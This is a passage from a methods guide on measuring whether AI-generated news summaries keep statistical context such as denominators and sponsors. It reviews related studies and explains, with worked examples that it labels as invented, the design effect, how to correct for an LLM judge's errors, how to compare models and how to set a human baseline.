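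Such cases were also uncommon. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, breaks down the changes in tone by direction. For each of four models, about 4% of review summaries became positive when the review was neutral or negative. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers.

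The statistical evidence is a little weaker than it looks. The researchers report a chi-squared value of 78, from a test of whether two percentages differ by more than chance. If the two groups were about the same size, that value implies around 660 decisions, or nine to ten per person. The test treats every decision as independent, but one person's decisions may be related, since a keen shopper may have said yes to everything. The gap between the percentages is wide enough that a stricter test would probably still find a difference.

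The experiment had no human-written summaries, so it can't show whether a positive summary by a person would sell as many headlamps. The purchases were also hypothetical. Most importantly for a tester, the summaries changed the tone of a review and did not drop the denominator of a statistic, so the result shows that a misleading summary can change decisions, but not how much harm a missing denominator does.

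### Models that stand in for readers

Recruiting several hundred people for each of 50 articles is expensive, and a tester may want a model to play the reader instead. Li and colleagues did this for news previews, the headline and image that people see on social media before they click. They built their collection in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1, playing an average news reader, saw only the headline and image and described what seemed to be happening and what it implied.
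2. The same model read the full article and described the event again.
3. It compared the two descriptions. A preview counted as misleading if the article substantially corrected the reader's idea of what had happened, why, who was responsible or how serious it was. Extra detail alone didn't count.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the same previews independently, and the researchers kept only those on which the two models agreed. They agreed on more than 84%.

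This produced 6,000 previews, half of them misleading by design, so the collection can't show how often headlines mislead in general. Three people checked the 1,000 previews in the test set and agreed with 94% of the labels. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.81.

Those figures are probably too favourable. The annotators saw the model's interpretations and its verdict before saying whether they agreed, and the researchers had already removed the cases on which the two models differed. The annotators had also read the article, so they had to imagine knowing less than they did. One disagreement was over a headline about Turkish soldiers standing guard in Istanbul, which didn't mention the attempted coup. The model interpreted the scene as routine security, but one annotator immediately thought of a major military operation and didn't find the headline misleading.

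Li and colleagues then tested whether other models could spot the misleading previews when given the full article. Recall is the share of misleading previews that a model caught:

| Model | Recall | Harmless previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (8 billion parameters) | 0.42 | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (235 billion parameters) | 0.76 | 4% |
| OMGuard (the 8B model after training on this task) | 0.88 | 16% |

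The researchers trained OMGuard to give a verdict and explain how a reader's impression would change. Of the three models, it caught the most misleading previews but also raised the most false alarms. False alarms matter more when few previews are misleading. If 10 in every 100 were misleading, OMGuard would flag about 23, about 9 of them correctly, while the 235B model would flag about 11, about 8 of them correctly.

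Newer models may make better stand-ins for readers. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on fact-checked public claims. The models could often predict what readers would likely conclude from a claim and a little context. They were much worse at identifying how the claim misled, particularly when it left something out.

A simulated reader is still a poor substitute for the article group in the experiment, because a current model will divide 131 by 1,204 correctly every time and many people won't. Simulated readers are most useful for screening a large set of summaries. The tester can then show human readers the summaries with the widest simulated gaps, plus a random sample of the rest to find what the models missed.

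### Repairing a text with three extra words

Li and colleagues also tested whether a small edit could remove the misleading impression. GPT-5 rewrote the 500 misleading headlines in the test set, adding at most three words to each. The same model-based check passed 78% of the new headlines when GPT-5 could rewrite freely, and 54% when it had to keep the original style and structure.

One headline was about Bernie Sanders campaigning in South Carolina on Monday, but the article was about hostility to Wall Street in both parties. The rewrite replaced "on Monday" with "amid bipartisan anti-Wall Street sentiment", adding three words. One annotator found the new headline misleading too, because it still focused on a single campaign stop.

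Models fixed misleading headlines far more often when they had an explanation of what was missing. In the free rewrites, they succeeded 79% of the time on average when working from their own explanation of the problem, and 85% when working from the reference explanation. When the researchers said only that a headline was misleading, the success rate fell to 17%. A tester who wants a chatbot to repair a summary should therefore name the missing item, as in "the 62% is a share of 212 gig workers", rather than just ask for a less misleading version.

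These were headlines written by people and paired with photographs, not AI summaries, and the photographs caused some of the failures. Free rewriting worked 46% of the time when the image was the main cause of the misleading impression, and 88% of the time when the text was. Text summaries don't have that problem, but they may have others that can't be found using this collection.

Few of the headlines seem to mislead the way a missing denominator does. An LLM judge placed 323 of the 500 in the broad category of missing background and conditions, which includes missing baselines for comparison. A smaller category, "misleading scale and representativeness", covers previews that make isolated cases look widespread or widespread cases look isolated. "62% of workers" belongs in this smaller category. Li and colleagues note that such cases often need a rewrite that states the scope of the claim,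 which can be hard to do in three words.

For the gig-work survey, adding three words can restore the sponsor and the denominator. "62% of gig workers have worked while ill" can become "Insurer's survey: 62% of 212 gig workers have worked while ill". The longer version still leaves out the online sellers, so a reader could go on thinking that the 212 were all couriers and drivers.

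## Analysing and reporting the results

Suppose a tester takes 60 news articles, asks one model for five 50-word summaries of each, and scores the 300 summaries with an LLM judge. The test and its results are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, each article has one main percentage and every summary repeats it. In a real test, some summaries will leave the figure out. The tester should report how many, because a model could raise its retention rate by dropping the figures that need the most context.

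### Retention for each context item

These are the judge's labels, before any correction for its mistakes. Each rate counts only the articles that contain the item:

| Context item | Articles that contain it | Kept | Kept where material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sample size | 50 | 200 of 250 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Population | 60 | 225 of 300 (75%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Interview dates | 40 | 102 of 200 (51%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
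| Denominator | 60 | 120 of 300 (40%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Category boundary | 30 | 45 of 150 (30%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |
| Sponsor | 40 | 8 of 200 (4%) | 6 of 150 (4%) |
| All items | – | 700 of 1,400 (50%) | 234 of 650 (36%) |

The pooled rate of 50% doesn't show that the model drops the sponsor 96% of the time. A model that kept each item half the time would have the same pooled rate, but it would name the sponsor for half of the surveys. The pooled rate also depends on which articles the tester chose. It would also rise to 58% (692 of 1,200) if the sponsor row were left out, even though the model's summaries would be the same.

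The rate for material items is lower, at 36%, partly because the model most often keeps the total sample size, which is material in only 10 articles. If a headline needs a single figure, it should be the rate for material items, with the rates for each item beside it.

### Why 300 summaries are not 300 independent observations

The usual formula gives a margin of error of about ±5.5 points for the 40% denominator figure, but it assumes 300 independent observations. Five summaries of one article are not independent, because they all depend on the same wording. All five will probably keep a denominator that appears in the article's first sentence, and all five may drop one that appears in a subordinate clause near the end, so the fifth summary adds very little information.

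The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this. It is the share of the variation that lies between articles rather than between summaries of the same article. At 0, summaries of one article are no more alike than summaries of different articles, and at 1 all five always agree. The *design effect* is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of the result. With *m* summaries of each article, it is

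design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The 300 summaries then contain as much information as about 88 independent ones (300 / 3.4). With this *effective sample size*, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 88), or about ±10 points.

Requesting more summaries of the same articles barely helps. Twenty summaries of each of the 60 articles would make 1,200, but the effective sample would rise only to 97, and it could never exceed 60 / 0.6 = 100. Two summaries of each of 150 articles would also make 300 summaries, with an effective sample of about 188.

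The value of 0.6 for ρ is an assumption, and real values vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured 0.74 for maths problems built from shared templates and about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same code repository. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from only 10 templates, the score's standard deviation was 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 for 100 templates. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. A tester should therefore estimate ρ from a pilot rather than use a value from another study.

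The tester can also avoid ρ by averaging the repeated answers to each question and calculating the standard error from those averages, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Here, each average is the share of an article's five summaries that kept the denominator. If those 60 shares have a standard deviation of 0.40, the margin is 1.96 × 0.40 / √60, which is again about ±10 points.

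Articles about the same survey belong in one cluster, as do different versions of one article. Similarly, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

The margin of ±10 points applies to news articles like these 60. For these exact articles, the margin is about ±3.5 points, because the only uncertainty is how much the model varies from run to run. The US standards institute NIST makes the same distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) and warns that two models may differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population of similar questions. Most readers will assume that a result applies to news in general, so the published margin should be the wider one.

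### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of truly kept items that it labels "kept". Its *specificity* is the share of items not kept that it labels correctly. Suppose that, for denominators, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85.

If the summaries really kept 100 of the 300 denominators, the judge would recognise 90 of them. It would also wrongly label 15% of the other 200 as kept, which adds 30. The total is 120, or 40%, when the true rate is 33%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction that reverses this arithmetic:

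corrected rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the denominators, the corrected rate is (0.40 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%. This judge overstates true rates below 60% and understates those above it, so the correction would raise an observed 80% to 87%.

The tester needs separate error rates for each kind of item. Applying the same rates to the sponsors turns 4% into −15%, which is impossible. A judge with a 15% false positive rate would have labelled the sponsor as kept in about 30 of the 200 summaries, but this one did so in only 8, so its specificity for sponsors must be higher. With so few kept, it is simplest for people to check all 200 labels, which takes a little over an hour at 20 seconds each. Suppose they do, and confirm all the judge's labels.

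When a tester samples separately from each of the judge's labels, they should scale the results up to the full test before calculating sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge labelled 120 denominators "kept" and 180 "not kept", and people check 100 of each. They agree with 75 of the "kept" labels and 94 of the others. Scaled up, that gives about 90 denominators correctly labelled "kept" and 11 that the judge missed, so sensitivity is 89%, specificity is 85% and the true rate is about 34%. Without scaling, sensitivity would be 75 / 81, or 93%, and specificity 94 / 119, or 79%. These give a corrected rate of about 27%, which is too low because "kept" labels make up half of the sample but only 40% of the test.

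The correction adds uncertainty of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a formula for it, which without their small-sample adjustments is

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the formula, *p* is the observed rate, *θ* the corrected rate, *q₁* the sensitivity and *q₀* the specificity, while *m₁* and *m₀* are the numbers of human-labelled items that were really kept and not kept. The formula assumes independent observations, so *n* should be the effective sample of 88 rather than 300. With 100 human labels of each kind, the margin is about ±15 points, and the true rate for denominators lies roughly between 18% and 49%. Even perfectly known error rates would leave a margin of about ±14 points, so more human labels would help little and the tester needs more articles to get a more precise result.

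### Comparing two models

Suppose model A keeps 40% of denominators and model B keeps 52%, before any correction. If the tester treats these as separate samples, the margin on the 12-point difference is about ±15, so it could easily be chance. But both models summarised the same articles, and an article that buries its denominator is hard for both. The tester should subtract A's share from B's for each article and analyse the 60 differences. Miller gives an equivalent formula:

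standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

The models' standard errors are *SE_A* and *SE_B*, and *r* is the correlation between their results across articles. If *r* is 0.5, the margin shrinks to about ±10 points, giving a range of 2 to 22 points for B's lead.

Six models make 15 pairs. Even if all six were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce almost one false difference on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test of whether any of the models differ. With only two models, it gives the same answer as the paired test.

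The tester also has to measure the judge's errors separately for each model. Suppose both models really keep a third of denominators, but the judge's specificity is 0.85 on A's summaries and 0.75 on B's. The measured rates will be 40% for A and 47% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 33% and 42%, which widens the false gap.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with real data. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler advises reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and making a weaker claim if they are poor or differ much between models.

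Model B's lead may also come from longer summaries. Suppose that when asked for 50 words, A averages 50 and B averages 70. When asked for 25, B averages 40 and keeps 36% of denominators. A straight line between B's two results gives about 41% at 50 words, almost the same as A's 40%. The tester should report the comparison both with and without this adjustment for length, because someone who asks for 50 words and gets 70 still receives more context.

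A quick check is whether B's lead is largest on the articles where its summaries are longest relative to A's. *STRUCTSURVEY* (2026), a paper on a system that writes surveys of research, correlated the extra length of the system's surveys with their extra score on two measures of overlap with a reference text. The correlation was 0.67 for single words and 0.39 for pairs of words, so length probably explained some but not all of the gain.

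### A human baseline

A retention rate of 33% for denominators doesn't by itself show whether the model or the 50-word limit caused the omissions. To find out, the tester can ask people to summarise the same 60 articles to the same limit. If they keep 35% of denominators, the limit is probably the problem, but if they keep 70%, the model is leaving out context that fits.

The writers should get the same instruction as the model, with no mention of statistics or context. Liu and colleagues gave their writers the models' prompt and banned AI tools, but let them consult sources such as Wikipedia. A retention test should not allow outside sources, because a writer could add a sponsor that the article never named.

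For the human baseline, it is better to have twenty journalists summarise three articles each than to have one summarise 60, because one person's habits would then determine the whole baseline. Allowing ten minutes per summary would be closer to newsroom conditions than allowing two hours, which would show what a careful person can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of people in a human baseline, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. A report on summaries should include the same details. Scorers should see the human and AI summaries mixed together and unlabelled.

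### Conclusions the test can't support

If all 60 articles came from one English-language newspaper, the result would cover only summaries of that newspaper's articles. Other publishers may put the methods elsewhere in a story, and the model may handle other languages less well. Results varied between broadcasters in the EBU's study, which suggests that they may depend on the source, although differences in grading may explain part of the variation.

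A sample from one publisher contains no information about how much publishers differ, so a wider margin of error can't account for those differences. In an extreme example from Qiu's results, all 40 programming tasks came from one repository, and intervals based on resampling repositories had 0% coverage because there was only one repository to resample.

A result applies only to the model version that produced it. In the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, Llama 3.3 overgeneralised far more often than Llama 2. A test of one model on one date is too narrow to support the headline "AI summaries drop the sponsor".

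A statistically significant result can still depend on which model judges the answers. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three models judge chatbots' answers to simulated mental-health patients. For the same answers, one judge found advice to seek medical help more often when patients gave few details, and another found it less often. Both differences were statistically significant. Across three kinds of advice, the judges' average agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.118.

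Those judges were small models (7 to 13 billion parameters) without an answer key, so a current model with a key should do much better. The advice to use several judges and publish their agreement is still sound. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences between three judges were the largest source of uncertainty in a safety test, and adding test items does not reduce that uncertainty.

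Failing to find a difference between two models is not evidence that they are equal. A measured gap of 3 points with a margin of ±10 is compatible with a true lead of 13. To show that two models perform about equally well, the tester has to decide in advance how large a difference is too small to matter. If that is 5 points, the whole interval has to lie between −5 and +5.

### A model results paragraph

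A report on missing context should include its own. The sponsor's interest needs a mention even if the sponsor had no influence on the work, and the definition of "kept" should be in the paragraph rather than an appendix. For the invented test, with an invented human baseline and sponsor, the paragraph could read:

> In October 2026, testers asked one version of Model A, through its API, to summarise 60 English-language articles from 12 British news outlets in exactly 50 words, five times each. All 60 articles stated the denominator of their main percentage. An estimated 33% of the summaries kept it (95% interval 18% to 49%, allowing for repeated summaries and the AI judge's errors). A summary kept the denominator if it gave it accurately, in any wording; vague descriptions did not count. Forty articles named the sponsor of their survey or study, but only 8 of the 200 summaries of those articles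 did (4%). Twenty journalists each summarised three of the articles at the same length, and 42 of their 60 summaries (70%) kept the denominator. The test did not cover other languages, other models or answers based on web searches. A newspaper publishers' association, which wants AI companies to pay for news, funded the test but did not choose the articles or score the summaries.
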